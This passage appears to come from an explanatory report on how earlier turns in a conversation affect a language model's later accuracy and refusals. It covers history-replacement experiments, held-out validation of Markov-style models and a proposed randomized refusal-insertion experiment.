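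When models did not reason first, their accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but errors still lowered their accuracy, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When Qwen3 models reasoned first, their accuracy stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing old reasoning from the context may have weakened the influence of earlier turns.

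Many fits in this field come from models that answered without reasoning, so the fitted coefficients may be far too high for models that reason. However, the task was very simple, and how a model adds numbers is a poor guide to when it will refuse or flatter.

Newer models still lose performance over several turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models 627 tasks, either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Splitting the tasks lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.19 to 0.22 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score when tasks came in one message but not the smallest loss. Capability on single questions therefore doesn't reliably predict stability, and a mathematical model of stability needs to be fitted separately to each new language model.

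### Predicting new conversations

A mathematical model should first predict conversations that were not used to fit it. If turns from the same conversation appear in both the fitting data and the test data, the model can learn that conversation's failure rate and appear to capture its dynamics. He and colleagues avoided this by holding out 20% of the questions, along with the whole conversation for each.

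The prediction also needs a baseline without carryover, and a constant average is too weak. In the earlier mixture of conversations with failure rates of 0.8 and 0.2, three predictions have the following long-run log loss (the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better):

| Prediction | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 |
| Two-state chain | 0.627 |
| Independent turns, with the conversation's own rate | 0.500 |

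The chain performs better than the constant average even though there is no carryover between turns, but clearly worse than the independent model. Applying the independent model to a new conversation requires inferring from the first few turns which rate applies. A good baseline should also allow for the difficulty of each question and the turn number.

The next test is whether a mathematical model can predict turns beyond those it was fitted to, for example the next forty turns from the first ten. For the falsehoods repeated to GPT-3.5, the two-state chain and the curve of accumulating evidence diverge only after turn fifty, where the data end. Longer conversations would distinguish between them, but a better fit to the first fifty turns probably would not.

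### Changing the earlier replies

Good predictions don't show that one reply causes the next. Showing that requires changing the earlier reply. Li and colleagues took 2,973 completed conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 (95% confidence interval for the rise: 0.013 to 0.041).

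The average effect is small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. DeepSeek's scores fell by 0.15. Among tasks scored as pass or fail, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures.

Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, so Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B rewrite its last reply in 40 conversations with the history unchanged. Replies written with the neutral history scored 0.36 higher than these control replies. The 40 conversations came from cases where the multi-turn format had gone badly, so the size of the gain doesn't apply to conversations in general.

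Part of the gain could have come from shortening the text. Length alone can lower accuracy, even when the extra text is blank space, according to research cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). To control for length, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. In 264 conversations, the gain was 0.068 with these long replacements and 0.069 with short ones, so length explains little of the gain.

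Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. The effect of a replacement was almost unrelated to its distance from the end of the conversation (a correlation of −0.005). If deviations faded by a constant factor each turn, early replacements would have mattered less than late ones. The result therefore counts against a single λ for such tasks, in which an early wrong assumption can matter as much as a late one. It is weaker evidence about tone or refusal. The measurements are also noisy. When Li and colleagues twice repeated the tests that had produced 60 of the largest effects, at temperature 0, only 43 effects had the same sign (positive, negative or zero) in all three runs. Some inconsistency is expected, because the largest effects in a first run tend to be the ones most inflated by chance.

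An experiment on refusal could avoid neutral filler. At a borderline request, the researcher samples replies until the model has produced a refusal and a compliance of similar length, then inserts one at random and continues with the same user message in either case. Because the choice is random, the earlier parts of the conversations differ between the two groups only by chance. A third group with an irrelevant reply would show how much any change of text matters. In an experiment on error correction cited in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, accuracy was 36% with no hint, 46% with a placebo and 79% with a correct hint, so the placebo alone produced about a quarter of the correct hint's gain.

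Suppose the model refuses the next request in 70% of 1,000 conversations with an inserted refusal and in 50% of 1,000 conversations with an inserted compliance. The difference of 20 percentage points, give or take 4, is a direct estimate of λ for requests of this kind. A two-state chain then predicts a difference of 4 points one turn later. If the difference is still 20 points, the effect of a refusal lasts longer than the chain predicts.
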